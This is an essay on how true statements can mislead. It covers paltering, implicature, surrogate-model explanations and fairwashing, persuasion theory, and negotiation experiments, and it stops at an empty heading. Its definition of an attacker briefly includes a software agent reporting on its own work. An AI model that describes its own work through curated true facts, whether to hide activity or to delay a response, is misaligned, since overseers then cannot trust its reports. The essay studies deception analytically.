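# Misleading explanations built from correct information

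## How a true explanation can mislead

An explanation can mislead even when every statement in it is true. The person giving it chooses which facts to include and how to arrange them, and the reader fills the gaps with a conclusion that the complete set of facts would not support. Philosophers of language and psychologists who work on negotiation have studied this. More recently it has become a concern in explainable AI, the field of computer science that tries to give people understandable reasons for the decisions of automated systems.

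A *curated explanation* is a set of true statements that someone has selected, ordered or framed to produce a particular belief. The *attacker* is whoever chooses the explanation because that belief serves them. An attacker can be a hacker, a company answering a customer, or a software agent reporting on its own work.

### Lying, omission and paltering

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement you believe to be false with the intention that the person you are addressing believe it. Much deception falls outside that definition. *Omission* means leaving out a relevant fact, and someone who stays silent hasn't lied because they haven't made a statement. *Paltering* means actively using true statements to create a false impression. In the encyclopedia's example, John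 asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before.

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) illustrates lying, omission and paltering with one example. A recruiter has interviewed candidates for a marketing job and found only one, Claire, who can do it. The recruiter would be lying if they told Claire that three other people would be just as welcome. Staying quiet when Claire remarks that there must be plenty of other qualified candidates would be omission. Paltering would be telling her, truthfully, that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials got interviews. Claire would then negotiate in the false belief that she is easy to replace.

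Paltering and omission overlap, since the recruiter's palter works only because Claire never hears how the other interviews went. But a recruiter who just stays silent can only exploit a belief Claire already holds or a question she fails to ask, whereas one who palters can create a mistaken belief in someone who had no view at all.

*Paltering* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009) breaks a full lie down into an intent to deceive, words that are literally false, and a listener who ends up deceived. A palter has the same intent and effect, but its words aren't false. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects to including the effect, and the objection seems right, because a lie or a palter is still one even if it deceives nobody. When confronted, a palterer can point to the exact wording and plead misunderstanding, which a liar can't do.

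The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2012) argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that, outside special contexts such as the witness box, misleading someone is no better than lying to them if everything else about the two acts is the same. Many people feel that misleading is the milder wrong. One defence of the misleader is that the audience drew the false conclusion itself and so shares the blame. According to Times Higher Education's review of *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*, Saul replies that a listener also has to do some work to grasp what a speaker has literally said, so the liar's audience participates too.

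### Implicature

An *implicature* is what a listener reasonably infers from a statement beyond its literal content. The term and its standard example come from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). A driver standing beside a stranded car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is open, or at least may be, and that it has petrol to sell. The passer-by didn't say this, but the reply would have been irrelevant otherwise. People expect contributions to a conversation to be relevant, true, clear and as informative as its purpose requires, so the listener works out what the speaker must believe for the remark to meet those expectations.

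Suppose the passer-by knows that the garage closed an hour ago. The sentence is still true. Grice writes that "what is said may be true—what is implicated may be false", and a speaker who quietly breaks one of these expectations will sometimes mislead. Adding "but it may be shut" would have cancelled the implicature.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys some experiments suggesting that people read meaning into the choice of facts. The psychologists Tetlock and Boettger told participants that a student called David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant details about David pulled both predictions towards the middle. In a later study, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the details came at random from the person's history, and the effect vanished. The details had apparently mattered because participants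 assumed somebody thought them worth mentioning.

Suspicion weakens the habit. In another experiment Miller describes, Dodd and Bradshaw gave people an account of a car accident that came from either a bystander or one of the drivers. Participants later recalled the account's incorrect presuppositions as facts when the source was the bystander, but not when it was the driver. The account contained errors, so the experiment didn't test true statements, but it suggests that an attacker is more likely to succeed when the reader can't see what the attacker stands to gain.

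### Every explanation leaves something out

Every explanation leaves things out, so gaps alone don't show that an explanation has been curated. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, describes a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of those has causes of its own, going back through the building of the road to the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. On Lewis's account, explaining the crash means giving *some* information about this history, and nobody could give all of it. One person may blame the tyre, another the drink and a third the upbringing that made the driver reckless, without disagreeing about what happened. They are picking out different parts of the same history for different purposes.

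Miller's survey finds that people rarely if ever expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. Their questions are usually contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, even when they leave the alternative unstated. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a poor answer to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would account for either. A contrastive explanation only has to cover the difference between two cases, so *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) considers it a promising form for automated decisions, simpler to produce than a complete account of how a model functions. But whoever chooses the contrast also chooses which causes the explanation includes, and can use that choice to mislead.

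So selection alone cannot be the fault. Lewis lists seven ways an act of explaining can be unsatisfactory, and only one requires a false statement. The explainer may give too little information, give information about the wrong part of the causal history, or leave a mistaken listener uncorrected. These failures are common, and can happen simply because the explainer is tired or badly informed.

Selecting true statements is misleading when the reader draws a conclusion that the full record would not support and the explainer chose the statements for that effect. A doctor who tells a smoker only the most frightening true facts about lung cancer is selecting for effect, but isn't misleading the patient, because the whole medical literature also supports the conclusion that the patient should stop smoking.

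Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, uses an example to isolate the role of intent. An invented health official, Fred, announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are falling. This is true, but tests are scarce. If Fred hasn't thought about how the public will take the announcement, he has misled people through negligence. If he carefully explains the shortage but somebody cuts that part before the interview goes viral, Fred has done nothing wrong, and any attacker is the editor.

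Saul's real example of such misuse is the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Its promoters combined accurate precinct vote totals from election officials with a true statement that an expert had made in 2006 about Benford's law, a regularity in the digits of certain sets of numbers that analysts sometimes use to look for election fraud. But the law does not apply to the first digits of precinct totals.

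Intent is usually the harder of the two conditions to establish. Anyone with access to the full record can check whether it supports the reader's conclusion, but there is seldom such clear evidence of motive.

### A lender's letter

In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a model that refuses anyone who earns under 30,000 and anyone who lives in certain postcodes. An applicant earns 24,000 and lives in one of those postcodes. The lender's letter reads: "We are unable to offer you a loan. We require an income of at least 30,000. Your stated income is 24,000."

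Every sentence is true. The applicant, who has every reason to think that a refusal letter sets out what stood in the way, infers that an income of 30,000 would bring the loan and that nothing else counted against the application. Both inferences are false. The model's rule has the form "refuse if A or B", and for this applicant A and B both hold:

| Income | Postcode | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
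| 24,000 | on the list | refuse |
| 34,000 | on the list | refuse |
| 24,000 | not on the list | refuse |
| 34,000 | not on the list | accept |

The applicant takes a second job, is earning 34,000 after a year and applies again. The model rejects the application again, this time because of the postcode alone. The applicant spent a year working to meet a condition that could never have been enough, and during that year had no reason to move house, try another lender or complain about the postcode rule.

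Miller's survey calls this structure "multiple sufficient causes", a term from the psychologist Harold Kelley for cases where any one of several causes would be enough by itself. On the simplest counterfactual test, something caused an event only if the event would not have happened without it. Neither the income nor the postcode passes that test, since the other would have led to the refusal anyway. Philosophers could therefore dispute a lender's statement that "we refused you because of your income". The letter above avoids this problem by stating a rule and a number and leaving the applicant to infer the cause.

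The same letter would not mislead an applicant with the same income whose postcode is not on the list, because income would be that applicant's only obstacle. To judge whether an explanation misleads, one therefore has to compare what the reader infers from the text with the record.

Intent varies in the same way. Perhaps the lender's software prints the first failed test and stops, and nobody considered how applicants would interpret that. The letter still misleads, but there is no attacker. If a manager chose the format because complaints about postcodes are expensive, the letter is a curated explanation. In either case, one sentence would correct it: "Income was one of two grounds for refusal; the other was your postcode."

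### Explaining a model that the reader cannot see

The applicant cannot look inside the lender's software. A *black-box model* is a decision model whose inner workings the reader of the explanation cannot see, because they are either secret or too complicated to follow. One common way to explain such a model is to build a *surrogate model*, a simple and readable model that imitates its decisions. *Fidelity* is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same decision as the black-box model. A surrogate that agrees with the lender's model on 950 of 1,000 applicants has a fidelity of 95 per cent.

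A *protected attribute* is a trait such as race or sex that a decision should not, or may not lawfully, depend on. A *proxy* is a permitted feature that is correlated with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Postcodes are a familiar example. Where ethnic groups live in separate districts, excluding certain postcodes can shut out most of one group even if the model holds no data on ethnicity. By not mentioning postcodes, the lender would then conceal possible discrimination as well as a second hurdle. *Fairwashing* is promoting the false perception that a model respects a standard of fairness, typically through a chosen explanation. An *auditor*, who checks a model from outside with limited access to it, is best placed to object.

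High fidelity means that a surrogate reaches the same decisions as the model it explains, but not necessarily in the same way. Miller draws a related distinction between an explanation, which describes how a system made a decision, and a justification, which gives reasons why the decision was good and need not describe how it was made. A surrogate can serve as a justification even though it looks like an explanation.

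### Four degrees of truth

"True" and "false" are too coarse for comparing cases like this. A four-step scale works better, and the lender could write a sentence that fits each step.

| Step | What the lender might write |
|---|---|
| True, with the relevant context | "You failed two tests, one on income and one on postcode." |
| True, but with a false implicature | "We require an income of at least 30,000. Yours is 24,000." |
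| True of the model's outputs but not of its workings | "A rule based on income and savings gives the same decision as our model for 95 of every 100 applicants." |
| False | "We take no account of where you live." |

The sentence about savings is the awkward case. Suppose the figure of 95 is correct, but the model uses postcodes and never uses savings. The sentence then describes the model's decisions accurately, but a reader who takes it as a description of how the model makes them will believe something false. If the lender drops the figure and presents the rule as the way the model works, the statement moves to the bottom of the table. The wording matters a great deal, and people who call surrogate explanations "accurate" often leave it unclear whether they mean accurate about the model's outputs or about its workings.

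The scale grades statements without regard to the speaker's beliefs, so its bottom step is not the same as lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by saying that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade is in fact there. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, even though his statement was true. Conversely, a lender who in good faith passes on a software supplier's false assurance has written something false without lying.

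The steps are not a ranking of harm either. Schauer and Zeckhauser conjecture that palters do more total damage than lies because they are harder to detect and rarely punished, though they admit that the damage would be hard to tally.

### What an attacker may want

The simplest aim is to cause a *wrong judgement*. The reader decides that a model is fair, a product safe or a refusal justified, when the full record would support the opposite conclusion. The lender's letter does this if it leaves the applicant thinking that postcodes did not affect the decision.

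Another aim is to hide an activity. The explanation accounts for something the reader has noticed, so that the reader stops looking. For example, an intruder copying files from a company's network might wait for a night of scheduled maintenance. When a technician asks why the network is slow, the intruder could forward the genuine maintenance notice. The notice is accurate, and the maintenance is slowing the network, but the copying is slowing it too.

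The last is a *delayed response*. It is the least demanding, because the false belief has to last only until it is too late to act on the truth. A company that has suffered a data breach can truthfully announce that it has found no evidence of misuse if it has not yet looked. Customers who would have changed their passwords that day wait for further news. The company may correct the impression fully and sincerely a week later, but by then anyone who wanted the delay has already benefited from it.

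## What theory says about selected true evidence

A more suspicious customer of the breached company could have reasoned that if the company had searched its records and found nothing, it would surely have mentioned the search. It said only that it had found no evidence, so perhaps nobody had looked. A reader who always reasons like this is hard to mislead with true statements. Economists and philosophers of science have built formal models of such readers and of more trusting ones. In these models, how much an attacker can gain depends mostly on what the reader understands about the selection.

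### Disclosure games

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller who can't lie can still mislead buyers by withholding information. The seller may make any true statement, however vague, or say nothing. For example, a seller with a one-ounce diamond can say it weighs at least half an ounce. Buyers can check every statement afterwards for free, and they know the seller knows the quality.

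Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10, every level is equally common, and buyers pay a price equal to the average quality they expect. If every seller stays silent, the price is 5.5. Sellers above 5.5, such as one of quality 9, lose by this, so they disclose their quality. Buyers then realise that the remaining silent sellers have qualities of 1 to 5, and they lower their offer.

| Sellers still silent | Price for a silent seller | Who gains by disclosing |
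|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

Buyers eventually take silence as proof of the lowest quality, and no information stays hidden. Economists call this process *unravelling*. The same reasoning applies to vague statements. In Grossman's example, a box can hold up to 100 apples and the seller says it contains at least six. Buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

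Grice's stranded driver also inferred more than the passer-by had said, by assuming that the passer-by was trying to help. Grossman's buyers instead assume that the seller is trying to profit, so they settle on the least flattering meaning the seller's words allow, and a palter can't mislead them. On these assumptions, a law against lying is enough to protect buyers, and also requiring sellers to disclose information adds no protection.

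Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who may conceal any of his data but not misreport it. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to reveal everything. Milgrom states that communication must cost nothing and that buyers must be able to detect that the salesman is withholding something. The lender's letter fails the second condition because an applicant who has never heard of the postcode rule has no reason to be suspicious when the letter doesn't mention postcodes.

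Costs stop the unravelling partway. If proving quality costs the seller 2, the process in the table ends with sellers of qualities 1 to 5 still silent and a price of 3. A seller of quality 5 could pay 2 to raise the price from 3 to 5, but would gain nothing. The obstacle needn't be money. Grossman mentions a doctor who could explain a contribution to the study of ulcers only by giving the patient four years of medical school.

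It also matters whether the seller might really have nothing to disclose. Suppose there are 200 sellers, 20 at each level of quality from 1 to 10. Half of those at each level have a test result, the others don't know their own quality, and buyers can't tell the two groups apart. The 100 untested sellers have to stay silent. If tested sellers of quality 1 to 4 also stay silent, the average quality of the 140 silent sellers is about 4.6, so tested sellers do better by disclosing a result of 5 or more and withholding a lower one. A seller who knows that the goods are of quality 1 then gets 4.6 for them. An attacker can therefore gain by falsely claiming not to know, provided the claim is believed.

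In both cases buyers overpay some silent sellers and underpay others, but they are right on average. Buyers who show *selection neglect* are not, because they treat the evidence they have seen as if nobody had selected it. They assume that a silent seller is an average seller and offer 5.5. Sellers with goods of quality 1 to 5 stay silent, so the goods are worth 3 on average and the buyers lose an average of 2.5 per purchase. Grossman's result depends on there being few such buyers, which laboratory experiments can test.

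### Bayesian persuasion

Someone who can choose which facts come to light can influence even a perfectly suspicious reader. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and who must by law report the full outcome. The judge knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. She updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

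Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits all of them, since each is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones.

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict |
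|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | convict all 60 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | acquit all 40 |

The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that 70 per cent are innocent. (Kamenica and Gentzkow give ties to the prosecutor, but clearing one more innocent defendant would break the tie and still leave 59 convictions.)

When the result points to guilt, the judge believes that the chance of guilt is 50 per cent, and she is right. Her beliefs are also correct on average, since 60 cases at 50 per cent and 40 at zero make 30 guilty defendants in 100. Bayes's rule guarantees this whatever investigation the prosecutor picks. But her verdict depends only on whether her belief reaches 50 per cent. The prosecutor therefore picks an investigation that gives her just enough evidence of guilt to convict, which produces as many convictions as possible when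 30 defendants are guilty.

The judge reaches the right verdict 70 times in 100, just as she would have with no investigation, but she convicts 30 innocent people. A stricter standard would protect most of them. If she required 90 per cent confidence, she would convict at most three innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones, and convictions would fall to 33.

All this assumes that the prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and can't hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to real arrangements that come close. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals accept a randomised trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the outcome stays the same even if the prosecutor may conceal results, as long as the judge knows which investigation took place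 and can verify whatever the prosecutor reports. This is because, like Grossman's buyers, a judge who knows that an investigation took place will assume the worst about a missing result.

They also prove that no other way of communicating with such a judge would win the prosecutor more convictions, so 60 per cent is the maximum. If the prosecutor used only true evidence and won 80 convictions in 100 from the same pool of defendants, the judge would have to be mistaken, either in her reasoning or about how the evidence reached her.

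The prosecutor also has to know what the judge believes at the outset. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) replaces the experienced prosecutor with one who knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. That rate is compatible with a guilty share as low as 20 per cent, if half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted were guilty, or as high as 70 per cent, if all of the convicted and half of the acquitted were guilty. An investigation designed for the wrong share could leave the judge's belief in guilt just short of the 50 per cent needed to convict, and the prosecutor would then win no convictions.

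### Persuasion by interpretation

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge always knows what a piece of evidence means, unlike most people reading an explanation. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study a persuader who can't hide or add data and can only suggest how to interpret a true record that everyone sees. An estate agent does this by telling buyers that prices in a neighbourhood are high because of the schools. Of the formal theories, this is the closest match to a misleading explanation, because people who receive an explanation have usually already noticed something, such as a refused loan or a slow network, and want to know how to interpret it.

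In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially treats every chance of success from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. In truth, the chance is the same for every company. The right estimate for the sixth company is then the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of attempts plus two, which gives 4/7, or 57 per cent. The persuader wants the investor to put money in, and suggests that the chance of success changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. The same formula then gives 4/5, or 80 per cent.

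The investor chooses between the two accounts by asking how likely each one makes the record:

- If one fixed but unknown chance governed all five companies, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is 1/60, or 1.7 per cent.
- If the chance changed after the second company, the probability is 1/3 for the two failures times 1/4 for the three successes, which is 1/12, or 8.3 per cent.

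The false account fits five times better, so the investor adopts it. It fits so well because the persuader picked the turning point after seeing where the failures stopped. An investor who took this into account would find the fit less convincing, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people don't.

This theory requires only the data to be true. In the example, "the last three companies all succeeded" is true, but "the first two no longer tell you anything" is false. A skilled palterer would say only the first sentence and let the investor infer the second. The theory therefore covers both curated explanations and false accounts of true facts, without distinguishing between them.

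A persuader can't make people believe just anything. In an example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, an investor named Pat thinks a fund has a 20 per cent chance of being good and will buy if that chance reaches 50 per cent. The fund had high returns last year. Pat believes that good funds have such years 75 per cent of the time and bad funds 25 per cent. Given these beliefs, the probability of a high-return year was 35 per cent, and Pat's estimate that the fund is good rises to 43 per cent, which is still too low for Pat to buy.

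A greedy broker might tell Pat that high returns prove a fund is good. But then only 20 per cent of funds would have high returns, and Pat's own view explains the returns better, so Pat wouldn't believe it. A cleverer broker says that all good funds and about 19 per cent of bad ones have high returns. This explains the returns exactly as well as Pat's view does and puts the chance that the fund is good at 57 per cent, so Pat buys.

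No account can do better than that, because a persuader can raise belief only as far as the starting probability divided by the probability that the reader's existing view gives to the data, here 20/35. Had Pat started at 10 per cent, the limit would have been 33 per cent and no story would have led to a sale. So people are easiest to mislead about facts that puzzle them. Share prices are an example. Schwartzstein and Sunderam examine a January 2019 chart of Amazon's share price, marked by an advisory firm with a "support" level where it expected the price to stop falling. They calculate that this kind of account makes the price record four times as likely as a random walk does, mainly because the analyst could choose the levels after seeing the prices.

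Extra data can also help the persuader. Facts with only one plausible reading limit the stories a persuader can tell, but a long record of ambiguous facts gives the persuader more material to interpret in their favor.

More careful readers might check an account against how often things happen. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) considers a decision-maker who rejects any account that distorts the frequency of the news. The clever broker's story would pass this test if Pat applied it, since it correctly implies that 35 per cent of funds have high returns. After a year of *low* returns, the broker could tell a different story that also passes and puts the fund's chance of being good at 31 per cent. Together, the two stories would leave Pat believing, on average, that the fund has a 40 per cent chance of being good, twice the starting figure. Such a rise in the average can never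 happen to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge. Ispano finds that a persuader can benefit from giving accounts that depend on the news and don't cohere with each other, although the decision-maker can sometimes benefit too.

In this theory, readers are most at risk when they can judge a story but can't think of a rival one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare them to a comedian's audience, who know whether a joke is funny but couldn't have written it. The persuader also does better by speaking to each of them privately, because a story that wins over one investor can put off another who started with different beliefs.

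### Selective sharing of real research

An attacker may not need a story at all if there is enough genuine research to choose from. Prompted by the tobacco industry's conduct, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a computer model of this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that could be slightly better or slightly worse, and is in fact better. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment. In every round, those who favour it try it on a fixed number of patients, share the results with the colleagues they are linked to, and update their confidence by Bayes's rule.

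In the model, policymakers do no research. They start out sceptical of the new treatment, and each hears from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every study and passes on to all the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly. Nobody falsifies or suppresses a result. Even so, under many of the model's settings, the scientists correctly became almost certain that the new treatment was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse.

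The propagandist relies on studies that point the wrong way by chance, which small studies do much more often than large ones. Suppose that the new treatment works 60 per cent of the time. About 17 per cent of ten-patient studies will still show fewer than five successes, whereas under 2 per cent of hundred-patient studies will show fewer than fifty. If scientists divide 1,000 patients into a hundred small studies, the propagandist can expect about 17 unfavourable ones, with an average success rate of 36 per cent. With ten large studies instead, the chance of getting even one unfavourable result is only about one in six.

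The number of scientists a policymaker listens to also matters. In the same example, suppose the policymaker considers only two possible success rates, 60 per cent and 40 per cent. Each success then counts as one unit of evidence for the new treatment and each failure as one unit against. A typical ten-patient study has six successes and four failures, a net score of +2. The propagandist's 17 or so studies add up to about −47. The policymaker therefore has to hear directly from at least 24 of the hundred research teams before their evidence outweighs the propagandist's. With hundred-patient studies, hearing from one team would normally be enough.

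In simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, policymakers did better when they consulted more scientists, when studies were larger, and when the new treatment was more clearly superior. Adding scientists to the field didn't reliably help, because if policymakers kept listening to the same number of them, the larger field mostly gave the propagandist more stray results to collect. A long scientific debate could also do harm by giving more time to a propagandist who was already winning.

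In one model, a propagandist runs honest studies but publishes only the convenient ones. The propagandist's best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. With 1,000 patients and a treatment that works 60 per cent of the time, one large study would almost certainly give the right answer. A thousand one-patient studies would produce about 400 failures, and the propagandist could publish only those.

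The policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' model treat the propagandist's studies as if they were a fair sample, which is selection neglect. A buyer in Grossman's model would ask why every study from this source pointed the same way. In the main version of Weatherall and colleagues' model, policymakers also count a study twice if it reaches them by two routes, although removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but left the results qualitatively similar. It is therefore generous to describe these policymakers, as Weatherall and colleagues do, as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them. Weatherall and colleagues accept that policymakers could adjust for filtered evidence, but they warn that some sensible-looking rules for doing so lead to lasting polarisation. The simulations show how selective sharing can affect people who take studies at face value, but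 not how many people do so.

### When competing persuaders help

In the disclosure games, there is good reason to expect an opponent to reveal whatever an attacker leaves out. A rival with copies of the test results would publish the ones from 1 to 4, which would expose the low-quality sellers. According to Hu and Sobel's summary of the theory in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure* (2018), when information is verifiable, one sender is enough under strong assumptions about preferences, and more senders help in general.

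Competition can also remove the prosecutor's advantage if the defence can commission its own tests. Of the 60 defendants the judge would convict, 30 are guilty. The defence could order a test that proves the guilt of one of those 30. That leaves 59 defendants, of whom 29 are guilty, and the judge now acquits all 59. The prosecutor would respond with a test that clears one innocent defendant, so that half of the remaining 58 are guilty and the judge convicts them. Each side has a reason to order more tests while any uncertainty remains, so the judge eventually learns who is guilty.

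Selective sharing gives a similar result if both sides have equal reach. If a second propagandist passes on only the studies in which the new treatment did well, the two together would share every study except those with exactly five successes, which favour neither side. Policymakers would get all the evidence favouring either side, even though both sources were biased.

Balanced reporting is a poor substitute for random reporting. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who, in each round, reports one study in favour of the new treatment and one against. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had reported two studies at random, and balancing the reports did not improve their beliefs in any setting. In the ten-patient example, a balanced pair of studies carries only about a quarter as much evidence for the better treatment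 as a random pair, because the journalist conceals the most informative fact, that favourable studies outnumber unfavourable ones by nearly four to one.

The outlook is worse when persuaders compete over interpretation. If one persuader wants the investor to back the entrepreneur, another wants the opposite, and the investor will consider any account, each persuader needs a story that fits the record better than the other's. The claim that fits best is that the record was inevitable whatever the entrepreneur's ability. It explains everything that happened but gives no information about ability, so the investor returns to the starting estimate of 50 per cent, when the correct estimate was 57 per cent. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that this kind of competition tends to neutralise the data. But it also protects the investor from a much larger error, since a single persuader could have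 raised the same investor's estimate to 99 per cent.

An honest expert can't fix this just by telling the truth. The 99 per cent figure already assumes that the investor knows the correct account but rejects it because it fits the record poorly. The expert would do better to tell a false story that happens to lead to the right estimate. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find one that fits the record 29 times better than the truth does, and the persuader could achieve at most 76 per cent against it.

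## Experiments on people given true but misleading statements

How far an attacker can mislead people with true statements depends on how many of them allow for what they haven't been told. Experimenters can estimate that number, which theory can't supply, by giving people true statements and then asking what they believe. Few experiments do exactly this. Some also let the sender make false statements. Others record only what people chose, or how they judged the sender afterwards, which doesn't show that anyone held a false belief.

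### Paltering in negotiations

Rogers and colleagues, who devised the example of Claire and the recruiter, ran two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering with nearly 1,800 participants. Only Studies 2 and 4b measured whether anyone came to believe something false.

| Study | Participants | Task | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot 1 | 100 online | Sort examples into lies, palters and omissions | Grasp of the categories |
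| Pilot 2 | 184 executives | Report their own habits as negotiators | Self-reported behaviour |
| 1 | 550 online | Choose a reply to a car buyer | Choice to deceive |
| 2 | 80 students | Sell land face to face | False belief, price, reputation |
| 3 | 155 online | Imagine selling land | Moral judgement, trust |
| 4a | 258 online | Imagine buying or selling a car | Moral judgement |
| 4b | 98 pairs online | Negotiate a land sale by chat | False belief, profit, moral judgement |
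| 5 | 255 online | Imagine paltering to a car buyer | Moral judgement of oneself |

In Study 2, each student played the owner of a piece of land, and a trained assistant posing as another participant played the buyer. The students knew that the buyer ran a company that built homes, and that the land was worth at most $44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. The researchers had them ask whether the buyer planned to develop it commercially. The buyer did plan to, and either admitted it, falsely claimed that the plan was for housing, or paltered by saying, truthfully within the role-play, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

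Afterwards, 92 per cent of the sellers who heard the truth believed that the buyer was planning commercial development, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the palter and 3 per cent of those who heard the lie. Each seller also wrote down the lowest price they would accept, which averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. The buyer always bid $60 million, and the deal price was the midpoint between that bid and the seller's lowest price. The palter therefore led to a price about $3.6 million lower than the truth did, which cost the student playing the seller about $1.80 in real bonus money.

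The lie lowered the seller's minimum slightly more than the palter did, but chance could easily explain the difference. With 80 students split into three groups, the data are also consistent with a lie lowering it by nearly $4 million more than a palter.

A more serious gap is that no buyer refused to answer or changed the subject. The sellers already knew that the company built homes, so many of them might have assumed that it planned housing even without the palter. Sellers who heard the palter were far more mistaken than sellers who heard the truth, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the mistake the palter created and how much it left uncorrected, which is the difference between paltering and omission.

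In Study 4b, ordinary participants played both the buyers and the sellers, negotiating by online chat for about eight minutes. This time the researchers told some buyers to palter, by answering the question about their plans with a true but indirect statement, and told others to answer it accurately and directly. Of the sellers whose buyers were told to palter, 83 per cent wrongly believed that the plan was for housing, compared with 38 per cent of the others. The second figure is high partly because 20 per cent of the buyers told to answer directly paltered anyway and 6 per cent lied. Another 16 per cent were never asked the question. The difference between the effects of paltering and of a straight answer is therefore probably larger than the difference between these two figures.

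Paltering didn't clearly pay. Among pairs that reached a deal, buyers in the paltering group made $1.6 million more than those in the honest group, or 16 per cent, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. But 15 per cent of the paltering group's negotiations ended without a deal, against 2 per cent in the honest group. Once Rogers and colleagues counted the failed negotiations, average profits were almost identical, at $10.6 million and $10.5 million. (The difference in failures loses its statistical significance if one compares buyers by what they actually said, although that comparison is no longer random.)

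Paltering damaged buyers' reputations once it was discovered. Before the researchers revealed the buyer's plan in Study 2, sellers trusted palterers and liars about as much as honest buyers. Afterwards, on a scale from 1 (very dishonest) to 7 (very honest), they rated honest buyers 6.0, palterers 3.0 and liars 2.3. Sellers' willingness to negotiate with the same person again fell by about two points for both palterers and liars. The online participants in Study 3, who only imagined the exchange, also trusted a palterer about as little as a liar.

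Palterers rate themselves as more honest than their counterparts rate them. In Study 4b, buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they had dealt with gave them 2.8. Study 4a found a smaller gap in the same direction when people imagined being the buyer or seller in a car sale. In Pilot 2, 52 per cent of executives said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21 per cent said they lied that often. About a third considered their palters honest, while 5 per cent considered their lies honest.

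Study 1 tested whether people would palter more often than lie even when paltering was less likely to earn them money. Participants had to answer a buyer who asked whether a used car had ever had problems, when it had twice failed to start in the past year. One group could tell the truth or say the car had never had problems. The other could tell the truth or palter by saying how smoothly the car drove and that it had started in the cold last week. Lying gave an 80 per cent chance of a $1 bonus and paltering only 60 per cent, yet 71 per cent of the second group paltered, while 55 per cent of the first group lied. A random number generator decided each sale and no real buyer read the replies, so the experiment measured how willing people were to mislead but couldn't show whether the palter would have worked.

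Rogers and colleagues chose the wording of the palters in most of their experiments, and whenever they measured reputation, they told the target about the deception. How often people discover palters in ordinary life remains unknown. Someone whose palter nobody discovers keeps the gain without harming their reputation.

In 2023 other researchers published evidence of fabricated data in four other papers co-written by Francesca Gino, one of the paltering paper's five co-authors. Gino denies fabricating data. Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49* records what Gino's four co-authors remember about who collected the paltering paper's data. Todd Rogers, Michael Norton and Maurice Schweitzer each answered that Gino was involved in data collection only for Pilot 2, the survey of executives. Richard Zeckhauser answered "Don't Know" for all eight studies. Rogers has posted the Pilot 2 data online, but the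 record lists no posted data for the other seven studies. If the three are right, the findings about false belief don't depend on anything Gino collected. Their answers don't show whether the data are sound, though.

### Missing evidence

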